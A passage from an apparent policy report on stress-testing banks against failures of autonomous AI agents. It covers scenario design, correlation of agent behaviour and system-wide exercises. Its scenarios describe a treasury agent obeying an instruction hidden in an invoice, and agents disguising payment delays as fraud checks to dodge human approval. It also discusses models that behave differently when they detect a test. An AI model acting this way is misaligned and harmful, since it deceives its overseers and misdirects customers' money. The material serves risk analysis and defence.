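Official warnings have become more urgent during 2026. In June, Breeden quoted the heads of the cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as saying that "the timeline is not years, it is months". PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, warned the same month that agents might take unauthorised actions that would be difficult or impossible to reverse.

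By October, American regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. An executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banking and markets within six months. According to ETNews, the head of the Financial Supervisory Service told the chairs of eight banking groups in Seoul that simultaneous AI attacks could become a persistent threat.

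These warnings are reasons to run a test soon. They are weaker evidence about how likely any particular scenario is, because officials have good reason to err on the side of caution and rarely publish the intelligence behind their warnings.

### A template for the scenario

The scenario needs a value for each of the following:

| Field | What the designer specifies | Where a defensible value can come from |
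|---|---|---|
| Initiating fault | What goes wrong, assuming that preventive controls fail | A real incident with the same mechanism, in any industry |
| Systems and permissions | What the agent can read, change and send, and up to what value | Each bank's permission records and its plans for the next year |
| Firms affected | Banks that share the model or supplier, including through other companies' software | Contracts and supplier lists |
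| Speed | Value of wrong actions per hour, and time taken to reach the next bank | Limits on the agent, the capacity of the payment system and past attacks |
| Time to detection | Hours from the first wrong action until staff recognise the problem | Past incidents and unannounced drills |
| State of the data | Intact, copied, lost or falsified | What the agent has permission to change |
| Market conditions | Payment volumes and market stress on the day | Records of past payments |

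The designer can defend a value by citing a similar past event or a measurement at the participating banks. Without either, the value is an assumption. The designer should label it as one in the scenario and try at least one alternative to see whether the result depends on it.

A scenario can be implausible even if each of its values is defensible. Suppose each of the seven values is severe enough to occur only one time in ten. If they were independent, all seven would occur together one time in ten million. But some of them are linked, since an attacker can wait for a busy day, and a fault that nobody notices has more time to spread. A designer should therefore choose severe values for two or three fields that would plausibly go wrong together, and ordinary values for the rest.

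The agents in a scenario should have the permissions that participating banks give their agents. If no participating bank lets an agent release payments without approval, the designer can use the permissions that banks plan to grant and set the scenario when those would be in effect. This also answers managers who say that their agents could never do what the scenario describes, because their own banks grant those permissions or plan to.

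Speed and detection together determine how much damage the agent does before anyone stops it:

wrong payments = value of wrong payments per hour × (hours to notice + hours to stop).

A scenario can take its pace from the Korean attacks, which hit seven firms in about five days. An intruder can move much faster within a single firm. CrowdStrike (2026) described a case in which criminals stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. The company sells protection against such attacks and probably picked a striking example, so five minutes suits a severe scenario better than a typical one.

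How quickly a problem is detected depends on who is harmed. If a payment goes to the wrong account, the intended recipient will probably complain the same day. Delayed payments or altered records may go unnoticed for weeks. AISI took up to an hour to stop an agent, but it could end its test without inconveniencing anyone. A bank that switches off a payment agent also stops legitimate payments, so its managers may hesitate.

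How the bank recovers depends largely on whether its records were lost or falsified. It can restore lost records from a backup. If an agent has falsified records, the backups may contain the false entries too, so staff first have to find the last version they can trust.

A scenario's market conditions should fit the cause of the disruption. An average day is the natural choice for a faulty update, because the supplier does not choose when the fault occurs. An attacker could pick a day of heavy payments, when an outage did more damage in the New York model.

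### Four cases

The table fills in the template for an invented group of twenty banks.

| Field | Hijacked treasury agent | Agent using unauthorised means | Faulty model update | Attack on many banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating fault | Hidden instruction in an invoice | Agent disguises delays to keep reserves above £1 billion | New version mistakes some payments for duplicates | Outsider directs agents at banks' supporting systems |
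| Permissions | Change payee details and release £150 million an hour | Schedule payments and record why they are late | Cancel payments and mark them as already made | Staff and supplier systems, then the payment queue |
| Banks affected | 1 | 3 | 6, then 9 | 5 |
| Speed | £750 million in five hours | A few more delays each day | All six within an hour of opening | All five in one day |
| Time to detection | 4 hours | 3 days, then 3 weeks | 2 hours | 1 day |
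| Data | Payee details falsified | Reasons for delay falsified | Payments wrongly marked as made | Copied, then falsified |
| Market conditions | Heavy payments at the end of a quarter | Calm until the day of discovery | Average day | Stressed day chosen by the attacker |

In one scenario, a bank's treasury agent follows a hidden instruction in an invoice, changes the bank details of several large payees and releases their payments. A payee complains after four hours, and the bank takes another hour to stop the agent. By then, the agent has misdirected £750 million. The bank then has to decide whether to hold its remaining payments while staff check the payee list.

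Thieves attempted a theft of this size without AI in 2016, when they tried to steal $951 million from Bangladesh's central bank and got away with about $81 million, of which only $15 million was recovered, according to Rodríguez Fernández. Planting instructions is also a real technique, and in AISI's July test an agent tried to plant some for other AI systems to follow. It is an inference that a bank's treasury agent would obey such an instruction and have enough authority to move the money. Only about 2% of surveyed British firms let agents complete actions with little human involvement, so at most banks this case is more plausible in the next year or two than today.

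A scenario can involve agents that use unauthorised means to pursue a goal. For example, three banks give agents built on the same model a similar goal for their reserves. The agents delay customers' payments, and the banks respond by requiring a person to approve any delay of more than an hour. The agents then record the late payments as waiting for fraud checks, because delays for that reason need no approval. Nobody notices until markets fall and another bank, short of money it expected that morning, asks questions. Switching off the agents does not solve the problem immediately, because staff cannot tell which payments really need a fraud check.

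In tests of hacking, models have disguised their activity and deceived people in pursuit of a goal. The scenario assumes that they would behave similarly in treasury work and that agents at three banks would find the same trick. The designer should also run it with one bank, because experiments on how similarly agents act may not support the assumption about three. The three days to detection come from AISI's incident. Three weeks is an assumption, but a modest one compared with the seven months Anthropic took to find one of its incidents.

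In one scenario, a supplier releases a faulty update to a shared model overnight. From the next morning, payment agents at six banks mistake some genuine payments for duplicates, cancel them and record them as already made. Complaints arrive within two hours, but each bank first suspects its own systems, much as the ECB's technicians suspected the wrong component in 2025. The supplier restores the old version by lunchtime, but the banks still have thousands of false entries to correct, and the agents they would normally use to check records run on the same model.

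The CrowdStrike failure supports the scenario's assumptions about how many firms are affected and how fast the disruption spreads. The designer has to infer that a model update would produce this kind of error and that banks would install the update without a long trial. Some banks may keep their current version of a model until they have tested the next one, so the designer should ask each participant how it handles updates before counting it among the six. If nearly all participants test updates first, a failure of the supplier's data centre would be a more plausible common shock.

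**An attack on many banks.** An outsider with little training sets AI agents to search twenty banks for weaknesses. Korean regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed, or 23%. At that rate, about five of the twenty banks would have deficiencies. Five may be too high for a group of large banks, because the deficiencies were relatively widespread among payment providers and online investment firms. The agents enter through systems that staff and suppliers use, and they copy customer data. In the severe version, they then alter the queue of outgoing payments at all five banks on the same day.

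The Korean attacks are evidence that attackers could enter through supporting systems and steal data from several firms in quick succession. It is an inference that they could move from there into payments, or attack five banks in a single day. But criminals have disrupted settlement before. Rodríguez Fernández cites the 2023 ransomware attack on the Chinese bank ICBC, which affected the settlement of more than $9 billion of assets backed by US government debt.

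The scenario should also let the attacker switch between AI models. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attacker used models from three developers in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If one developer had cut off access, the attacker could probably have continued with the other two. Participants should not assume that the attack ends when a single AI company blocks an account. Korean authorities are considering loosening the rules that separate banks' internal networks from the internet, so that banks can use more AI in their defences. A designer there may need to run the scenario under both the old rules and the new ones, because AI defences could catch the intruder sooner but the extra connections give it more ways in.

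## Estimating how alike AI agents will act

In one of the scenarios above, treasury agents at three banks find the same way to disguise late payments. If each agent had a 5% chance of doing this, independently of the others, all three would do it about once in 8,000 trials. If the agents tend to act alike, it could happen far more often, so a tester has to quantify how alike they are. Breeden made a similar point about markets in June, warning that agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all respond in the same way to similar prompts, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026).

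### How correlation changes the size of a shock

Suppose 1,000 agents manage equal amounts of money, and each has a 2% chance of selling in a given hour. On average 20 of them sell, whether or not they are alike. But if they are alike, far more of them sell in a bad hour.

The usual measure of similarity is the correlation r between two agents' decisions. It is 0 if knowing one decision is no help in predicting the other, and 1 if the two always match. If every pair has the same r, and σ is the standard deviation of a single agent's decision, then

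variance of the average decision = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n.

For independent agents this is simply σ² ÷ n. A crowd of n correlated agents therefore varies as much as a smaller crowd of independent ones:

effective number of agents = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 1,000 agents and r = 0.1, the effective number of agents is 1,000 ÷ 100.9, or about 10. The standard deviation of one agent's decision is √(0.02 × 0.98), or 14 percentage points. The standard deviation of the share of agents that sell is 14 ÷ √1,000, or 0.44 points, if they act independently, and 14 ÷ √9.9, or about 4.4 points, if they are correlated. In an hour two standard deviations worse than average, about 11% of the correlated agents sell, compared with 3% of independent ones.

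| Correlation r | Effective number of 1,000 agents | Standard deviation of the share selling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.44 points |
| 0.01 | 91 | 1.5 points |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.4 points |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9.9 points |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 11.7 points |

Adding more agents barely helps, because the effective number of independent agents can never exceed 1 ÷ r. The table also suggests that better data would be most valuable when r is low, since the standard deviation triples between r = 0.01 and r = 0.1 but rises by less than a fifth between 0.5 and 0.7.

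The formula assumes that all agents control the same amount of money. If they don't, the tester can replace n with 1 divided by the sum of the agents' squared shares of the money. For example, if one company's treasury agent controls half the money and 999 household agents split the rest equally, n falls from 1,000 to about 4, even before the tester accounts for correlation.

The standard deviation is also a poor guide to the very worst hour, because different patterns of behaviour can produce r = 0.1. In one pattern, the agents decide independently in nine hours out of ten and all copy a single decision in the tenth. All 1,000 then sell together about once in 500 hours. In another, nobody sells in five hours out of six, and in the sixth each agent has a 12% chance of selling. A bank that can withstand losing 15% of the money would almost always survive the second pattern, but the first would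 eventually break it. A tester should therefore check both r and how often nearly all the agents act together.

### Agents deciding whether to leave a fund

The most detailed experiment on this question is in *Ex Machina*, an ECB working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues. They took a standard economic model of a run on an investment fund and replaced the human investors with AI agents.

The fund has 50 investors with one share each. Thirty are agents that can redeem (take their money out now) or stay, and the other 20 always stay. An agent that redeems gets 1. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay it, because it sells in a hurry, and those who stay bear the loss. If W investors redeem, an agent that stays gets

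payoff = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W),

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. Economists call this the fundamentals.

At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems, 1 if 20 investors do, and 0.79 if all 29 other agents do, so an agent's best choice depends on what the others choose. When θ is below 0.5, an agent should redeem whatever the others do, and when θ is above about 0.77, it should stay whatever they do. Between those values, expectations of a calm fund and of a full run are both self-fulfilling.

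Some of the agents used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. The software keeps a score for redeeming and a score for staying at each level of θ, usually picks the action with the higher score, and then updates that score:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × payoff just received.

The agents trained for 500,000 rounds, experimenting at random less and less often. In the basic game, all 30 agents redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. An investor who expected each of the others to be equally likely to redeem or stay would switch from redeeming to staying at the same point. The thresholds probably match because the other agents act almost at random early in training.

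Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default. The fund now paid 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. This left the average payoff unchanged, so in theory behaviour should not have changed. But the Q-learning agents kept redeeming until θ reached about 0.85, well into the range where staying is better whatever the others do.

The cause is what psychologists call the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. At θ = 0.8, staying pays 1.6 on average if the others stay. Each default pays nothing and cuts the agent's score for staying by a tenth, so five in a row lower the score from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. The agent then redeems and seldom tries staying again, so its score for staying remains too low. Its departure also reduces the payoff for those who remain, which makes them more likely to redeem. Making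 the losses in a default smaller, while keeping the average return the same, greatly reduced the effect. When investors who stayed got 0.75 in a default instead of nothing, the switching point fell by about 0.2.

The other agents used a language model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, and each got the same prompt in a separate call. They all redeemed when θ was below 0.5 and all stayed when it was above 0.77. Default risk made almost no difference, because the model calculated average payoffs instead of learning from past losses.

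In the middle range, however, the language-model agents made different decisions. Anand and colleagues used a second model to analyse the agents' written reasoning. At θ = 0.55, the agents calculated correctly that staying would stop paying once about 13 others redeemed, but they disagreed about how many would. Agents that expected the others to choose the best joint outcome stayed, while those that expected caution, assumed even odds or planned for the worst case redeemed. The prompt gave them no reason to prefer one assumption to another, so tiny numerical differences between calls could change the decision.

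Next, each agent received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. This made the agents reason more alike. In the run that Anand and colleagues analysed at θ = 0.55, every agent concluded that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below some cutoff, and that it should do the same. Sixteen redeemed and 14 stayed, now because their estimates differed. The Q-learning agents became more inclined to redeem when the estimates were poor, though the differences between estimates kept them from all redeeming together.

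*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a shorter article by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), presents private information as a possible remedy for the language models' lack of coordination. Private information makes the agents more predictable, which helps a tester, but it would not prevent a run, because all the agents would leave if θ fell well below their shared cutoff.

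The experiment also shows that r can depend on whether θ is held fixed. Across the whole range of θ, the language-model agents' decisions are strongly correlated because they all leave weak funds and stay in strong ones, but at a fixed θ of 0.6, two agents' decisions may be almost independent. If the scenario specifies the bad news, the average selling rate already includes the agents' common reaction to it, so r should measure only the similarity that remains, to avoid counting that reaction twice.

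### When agents see others leaving

Each language-model agent in the fund game decided once. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated a bank over 12 rounds, so damage could accumulate from one round to the next. The 15 depositors, all running on the same model, could leave their money in the bank or withdraw it. They could not talk to one another, but they saw the bank's overall condition one round late. The bank would have survived if they had left their money in, but it failed in 77% of the runs. With four of the seven models tested, it failed every time.

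This is consistent with the ECB result because Fu and colleagues deliberately chose numbers that made both survival and failure possible. Their bank therefore resembles the fund in its middle range, where the language-model agents split. Unlike in a one-off game, a split in a repeated game affects later decisions, because the bank sells assets at a loss to pay those who leave and the remaining depositors see a weaker bank in the next round. Disagreement among agents is little protection if the first few withdrawals give the others a good reason to follow.

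The design probably makes the agents look less alike than they are. Each agent reported a probability of withdrawing, and a computer then drew its action at random, which adds independent noise that might be absent if the agent made the decision itself. The rules also mattered, as the failure rate fell to 26% when depositors could form coalitions that bound their members to stay. A tester therefore can't look up r as a fixed property of a model, like its size.

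Contact between depositors has a similar effect. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, a 2026 paper on language-model depositors, found that under the same stress on the bank, withdrawal cascades were more likely and faster when depositors were better connected. Shared depositors also spread trouble to a second, healthier bank.

### An agent managing a payment queue

The best available experiment on payments comes from Aldasoro and Desai (2025), economists at the BIS and the Bank of Canada. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, they asked OpenAI's o3 model to act as a bank's cash manager. In the first task, it had $10 available and two $1 payments waiting, and it might have to make an urgent $10 payment in the next period. It held back both small payments in all ten runs. It did the same in all ten runs when the chance of the urgent payment was only 1%, and in seven of ten when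 the chance was 0.1%.

The second task added a likely incoming payment, and the model gave the same answer in nine of ten runs. In the third, it had to decide how much money to set aside at the start of the day, with costs for holding money, delaying payments and borrowing. In eight runs it chose $5, which was just enough to make every payment if two incoming $5 payments, each 99% likely, arrived on time.

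Each answer is sensible for one bank. But if many banks did the same, they would start the day with little spare money, relying on one another's payments, and then hold those payments back in case something urgent came up. This is roughly how a payment system seizes up. Aldasoro and Desai did not test several agents together. In a later policy brief, they warned that widespread use of similar models could lead to correlated behaviour, and recommended simulations with many agents before any system-wide use.

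The first task helps somewhat in choosing the trigger for hoarding in the New York outage model. The o3 agent held back payments when it had no deficit at all, let alone the worst of the year. But its choice was easy, because the prompt put no cost on delay and the possible urgent payment equalled its entire balance. The result supports testing a much lower trigger, perhaps for small payments only, but doesn't show exactly where to set it.

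Even if ten answers to one prompt are identical, r between banks may be less than 1. Banks have different queues, so agents following the same rule may act differently at 11 a.m. A shock that leaves many banks short of money at once would remove much of this variation.

### Agents in simulated markets

More of this research has studied markets than payments. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025), language models place orders in a simulated stock market, each with a short instruction to act as a particular sort of trader. The same model could behave as a value investor, which buys when the price is below its estimate of a share's worth, or as a momentum trader, which follows recent price movements. The agents kept to their instructions even when this lost them money.

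On this evidence, two banks that use the same model with different instructions could trade quite differently, while a popular instruction template might make agents act alike even if their models differ. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this, because in a market where agents exchanged books on behalf of the company's staff, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But that experiment measured how well agents bargained, which is only loosely related to whether they would all sell at once.

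Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, estimated the correlation more directly. They gave seven models 64 trading situations, removed the part of each model's response that followed the gap between the price and the true value, and compared what was left. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, but whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If that holds in practice, using several suppliers would protect banks from one supplier's faulty update but might do little to stop herding.

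The variance of a single model's remaining behaviour was 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. That minimum equals r × σ² in the formula above, so r is about 0.48, and any number of such agents is equivalent to at most about two independent ones.

This figure is probably too high for individual trades, because Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model before comparing models, which removes much of the randomness in a single decision. The averaged answers also included reactions to price trends and analysts' opinions, so some of the similarity may come from models reacting reasonably to the same news. If the scenario already includes that news, the tester should use a lower figure.

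Ross and colleagues also ran a market with one model at a time alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The more AI agents took part, the closer the price stayed to the true value. Then they gave every agent eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When only AI agents traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Similar behaviour helps while the shared view is right, so a high r should widen the range of outcomes in a test but not necessarily worsen the average.

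A second estimate of r comes from forecasting. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents, mostly running a small model from Meta, bet on the answers to 50 questions. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that ten such forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, which implies an r of about 0.68. The ten were also all right or all wrong unusually often, so there is evidence for the pattern in which agents sometimes act as one.

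Wang and Saxena studied the extreme case and found that three recent models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google each sold an entire shareholding after one fake headline. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved this way, the headline caused a crash in every run. Without any false news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash like the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%. Wang and Saxena copied the behaviour of a few models to hundreds of agents, so they assumed much of the similarity that a tester wants to measure. Their results are better evidence of what high correlation could do than of how common it is.

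*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, describes other reasons agents might act alike, such as training on the same financial texts and automatic sell orders that trigger together. Direct measurements of similarity are scarcer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that research on AI forecasting has focused on accuracy, although the correlation between models' errors matters more for this kind of risk.

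BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), a partnership with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, will compare language-model fund managers with rule-based ones in a simulated market. It will record how they interpret information, divide money between investments and respond to limits over time, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less correlated. BIS also plans to examine whether agents amplify stress and to test ways of influencing their behaviour. It intends to produce a working prototype and a report, but no findings have appeared. The project page, last updated on 4 June 2026, lists the work as ongoing. The project could supply a much better r for investment funds, but payments and deposits would need separate experiments.

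### Where simulations could mislead

Several of these results come from older models. The fund and payment experiments used models from the first half of 2025, and the forecasters' model dates from 2024. Aldasoro and Desai repeated key tasks with the newer GPT-5 and got consistent answers, which is reassuring about that one behaviour. Ross and colleagues found that more capable models act more alike, so older experiments may understate r. However, they tested only seven models, and extending the trend to much stronger ones would be risky.

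The games also leave out things that make real agents act differently. In the fund game, all the agents have the same amount at stake, the same goal and the same deadline. Real customers have different bills to pay, and their agents have different permissions and check the news at different times. But the games also mostly leave out the rumours, shared news feeds and visible queues that could make agents act alike.

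Small changes to a prompt can also affect how agents act. Anand and colleagues rewrote the fund game without any mention of finance, and fewer of the language-model agents redeemed in the middle range. They suspect that training on human feedback makes models more cautious when a prompt mentions money. A version that described the fund in everyday language gave much the same result as the original. An estimate of r from a single wording could therefore partly reflect how agents react to that wording.

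The hardest problem, which Breeden raised, is that a model may behave differently in a test. An agent that detects signs of a test might give the prudent answer an examiner would seem to want. If hundreds of copies did this, the simulation would show a calm, well-coordinated market, but the real market might behave differently.

A milder version of this may have affected the fund game. When the agents had private estimates of θ, they sometimes identified the problem in their reasoning as a "global game", the textbook theory that predicts the cutoff rule. They may have been solving a familiar exercise instead of deciding what to do with money. Anand and colleagues tried their alternative prompts only on the game without private estimates, so this doubt remains for the version with private estimates, where the agents coordinated best.

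A bank can make its agent less likely to recognise a test by running a copy of it on live data, under ordinary working conditions, without letting it send orders. The bank can then compare the copy's decisions with those of the working agent, and with decisions in the simulation for similar days. Checking the agents' reasoning for mentions of a test also helps, but an agent may recognise a test without writing that down.

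### From experiments to a range for r

The most direct approach is for a tester to run the participating banks' own agents through the same scenario many times. If n agents take part in each run, p is the average share that sell, and V is the variance of that share between runs, then

r = (n × V ÷ (p(1 − p)) − 1) ÷ (n − 1).

Suppose 30 agents take part, 40% sell on average, and the share that sells has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between runs. V is then 0.04 and r is about 0.14. If the agents acted independently, the standard deviation would be about 9 points. The three runs that Anand and colleagues made with language models are far too few for this calculation, and a tester would probably want at least a hundred. The runs should vary the wording of prompts and any news the scenario doesn't specify. They should also cover the same length of time as the scenario, because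 agents that check prices at different minutes may look independent over one minute and very similar over an hour.

Laboratory agents have no customers, so the tester then has to adjust for everything that makes live agents differ:

live r = laboratory r × share of the variation in live decisions that comes from the model.

This assumes that the rest of the variation is specific to each customer and independent across customers. If the laboratory r is 0.5 and only a fifth of the variation comes from the model, r in live use is 0.1. In a crisis, frightening news may outweigh customers' individual reasons for moving money, and r would rise towards 0.5. The one-fifth share is a guess, but banks could estimate it from their records of what agents did.

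The published experiments support the following starting values, though only loosely:

| Situation | Starting value for r | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Different owners, instructions and models; moderate stress | 0.1 | The 0.48 from Ross and colleagues, assuming that a fifth of live variation comes from the model |
| Different models reacting to the same alarming news | 0.5 | Ross and colleagues, without that reduction |
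| Same model and very similar instructions | 0.7 | *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* |
| A false headline that every agent believes, or a fault in a shared model | 1 | Wang and Saxena for the headline; an assumption for the fault |

A tester should also try 0.01, because the lowest value in the table rests on the weakest assumption and the results are most sensitive there. If a bank fails even at 0.01, correlation is not its main problem. If it fails only above 0.5, the authority should find out whether agents at different banks share a model and instructions.

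When only some banks share a model, the tester can average r over all pairs of banks. Suppose nine of twenty equally large banks share a model, with r = 0.7 for each pair among those nine and 0.1 for every other pair. The average is about 0.21, and the twenty banks behave like about four independent banks.

The same range can be used to estimate how likely the three treasury agents are to all disguise their delays. If each has a 5% chance of doing so and they act independently, the chance that all three do is one in 8,000. If their correlation comes from sometimes acting as one, r = 0.1 raises that chance to about one in 200, and r = 0.5 raises it to about one in 40. The 5% figure is invented, but the comparison supports keeping all three banks in the scenario when their agents share a model and a goal. If the models and goals differ, the version with one bank is easier to defend.

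## Running the test across many institutions

Testers can use an estimate of how similarly AI agents act only if the test covers many institutions at once. A bank tested alone, as in the ECB's 2024 test, can plan to borrow from other banks even though they may be short of money too.

Plans to sell assets have the same weakness. A fund manager who answers alone can assume that somebody will buy the fund's bonds at roughly today's price, even if every other manager intends to sell the same bonds at the same time. The Bank of England ran its system-wide exploratory scenario from June 2023 to November 2024 to check such assumptions against one another.

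### The first system-wide scenario, round by round

About 50 firms took part in the Bank of England's exercise (2024), including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and central counterparties. The Bank chose them to cover most of the markets it cared about, and they accounted for over 60% of trading in gilts (British government bonds). It also spoke to about 20 other firms. AIMA, the hedge funds' trade body, says participation was voluntary. The Bank did not grade individual firms, which probably made it easier for them to answer candidly.

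The Bank first collected data on each firm's exposures and the order in which the firm would take steps to raise cash. It used the data to model how firms might respond to different shocks, then wrote the scenario and sent it out in November 2023. In the scenario, a geopolitical crisis shakes markets for ten business days. Gilt yields rise by 1.15 percentage points, the extra yield that investors demand on sterling corporate bonds rises by 1.3 points, and a medium-sized hedge fund defaults. Participants received the paths of about 40 market prices and indicators, along with a day-by-day story that ended with a recession possible but not certain.

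In the first round, funds, insurers and pension schemes worked out their losses and cash needs for each day and explained what they would do. Banks reported how much they would lend to these clients and which bonds they would buy from them. Everyone estimated margin, the cash or securities that traders must hand over as collateral when prices move. Because both sides of many relationships had answered the same question, the Bank could compare their answers and add up the totals.

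The non-banks faced about £94 billion of margin calls, met most of them by pledging securities, and then began to rebuild their buffers. Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which pension schemes use to hedge their future payments, asked the schemes for £16.5 billion. Many schemes raised the money by following instructions agreed in advance to sell particular assets at any price. Pension schemes, funds and insurers tried to sell about £6.5 billion of high-quality sterling corporate bonds. Banks were willing to hold only around £4 billion, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. The Bank concluded that this market could face a "jump to illiquidity", in which sellers arrive much faster than buyers and prices have to fall quickly.

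Before the second round, the authorities met participants and told them where their expectations differed from other firms' answers. The Bank also made the scenario worse to reflect what firms had said they would do, so corporate bonds lost more value and repo loans and hedges became harder to get. In the second round, most banks cut the amount of corporate bonds they would hold by at least 20%, but a few kept or raised theirs, so the total fell only slightly and the three largest buyers became more important.

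The second round lets a paper exercise detect a spiral, because firms respond to conditions that their own first answers helped to create. It can also give some reassurance, as when the Bank found no evidence that falling corporate bond prices would set off significant further sales.

### Expectations that proved inconsistent

The widest gap in expectations was over repo. More than half of the fund managers counted on additional repo to meet at least some urgent cash needs, but over a third of these managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have provided it. Banks would have renewed almost all existing gilt repo loans, but would have lent more to fewer than 20% of the participating clients. They had the money to lend but worried about which client might default next. Each bank's caution was reasonable when considered alone.

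Members of central counterparties overestimated the initial margin they would have to pay, which is collected in case a member defaults. Their median estimate was nine times the central counterparties' own. The members had extrapolated from earlier crises, but the central counterparties' models already included those crises, so margin requirements rose little. The overestimate did no harm here, but the same method could produce an underestimate in a crisis unlike recent ones.

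Firms predicted one another's behaviour well when it followed a simple public rule or a written agreement. This is mildly encouraging for a test of AI agents, because an agent with hard limits is easier to predict than a nervous credit committee. But an agreement can also be harmful, as with the pension schemes' instructions to sell at any price.

The results soon became outdated because they were based on firms' positions on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were net lenders of cash in the gilt repo market. By late 2024, hedge funds were net borrowers of around £50 billion. The Bank of England estimated that a similar shock, together with a 10% cut in repo lending to hedge funds, could then cause up to £5 billion of extra gilt sales, compared with £4.7 billion in the whole exercise. Banks would have been unwilling to absorb any further sales. An AI agent's settings can change overnight,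 so a test of agents could be out of date before the authority publishes the results.

The Bank is now using the method on private markets, and AI is one candidate for the next exercise. More than 40 firms are taking part in the current one, including 17 asset managers that the Bank does not regulate (Milliken and Seers, 2026, *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock*). The scenario is a five-year recession (Bank of England, 2026, *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario*). People still have plenty of time to decide when the method is extended from ten days to five years, but not when it is shortened to ten minutes.

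### Rehearsing the decisions

Britain's financial sector also rehearses crises in exercises such as SIMEX. In November 2018, 29 firms and market operators practised coordinating their response to a simulated long outage at one of the world's most important banks and agreeing what to tell the public (Data Protection Report, *Bank of England cyber resilience exercise*, 2019). The exercise also brought together the executive group through which firms and authorities talk in a crisis (Markets Media, *Bank of England Sector Resilience Exercise*, 2019). SIMEX 22 lasted two days and involved 50 regulated firms (QA Financial, *UK market organises major op resilience exercise*). The 2024 scenario was an infrastructure failure so serious that the whole sector had to shut down and restart (Bank of England, *SIMEX 24 testing the UK financial sector resilience*, 2024).

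A calculation might show that a bank needs £3 billion by 4 p.m. and could borrow it against its bonds. In a rehearsal, the treasurer may discover that the only colleague who can authorise the loan is on a plane, or that the lender wants written proof that the bank's systems are clean. Many of the numbers in a calculation also depend on decisions that the calculation doesn't show. For example, assuming that the bank stops the agent after one hour means assuming that somebody noticed the problem, believed the warning, had the authority to act and was willing to interrupt customers' payments.

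In November 2025, 38 central counterparties around the world simultaneously rehearsed handling the default of the same fictional member, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publish key observations and findings* (2026). They managed it, but Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes 2025 CCP Global Default Simulation findings* reported that several needed the same experienced people at once, such as traders who could hedge the failed member's positions. A model of losses would not normally include this overlapping demand for staff.

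Rehearsals are much worse at measuring the size of losses. Players can agree that a problem is serious without learning whether it would cost £50 million or £5 billion. They also know that nobody will lose money if they choose badly. The Bank therefore has good reason to run both calculations and rehearsals on related scenarios. In October 2026 the sector simulated disruption at a global cloud provider, a scenario similar to the one in this year's operational stress test, CORST26.

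Authorities are beginning to practise for AI as well. British authorities planned a December exercise on several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI (the most capable models), according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The U.S. Department of the Treasury announced that the G7 countries had simulated a cyber attack on all their financial systems this year. In October, the G7 finance ministers approved discussion-based drills on frontier AI, according to Sellers's *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (2026).

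### When the event lasts minutes

If payment agents at several banks react to one another within seconds, a committee that meets half an hour later can only deal with what the agents have already done. A tester can still adapt the Bank's method by collecting the early decisions in advance.

Before the exercise, each bank submits what its agents are allowed to do and what makes them act. For an agent with fixed rules, this could be one line, such as "hold non-urgent payments when reserves fall to £1.5 billion". An agent built on a language model may have no such rule, so its bank would submit the agent's instructions and hard limits, and a record of its choices in a set of standard situations. The tester would turn these into probabilities, using the correlation r from the previous section to make similar agents act alike. Banks should also say how long a person would need to notice and override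 the agent.

A simulator then runs the fast phase. Suppose Bank A pays Bank B, Bank B pays Bank C, and Bank C pays Bank A, each at £100 million a minute. Each bank's agent stops sending payments when the bank's reserves fall to £1.5 billion. At 10:00 a faulty update stops Bank A's agent.

| Time | Event | Bank A's reserves | Bank B's reserves | Bank C's reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Bank A stops paying | £2.0 billion | £1.8 billion | £2.5 billion |
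| 10:03 | Bank B's agent reaches its limit and stops | £2.3 billion | £1.5 billion | £2.5 billion |
| 10:13 | Bank C's agent reaches its limit and stops | £3.3 billion | £1.5 billion | £1.5 billion |

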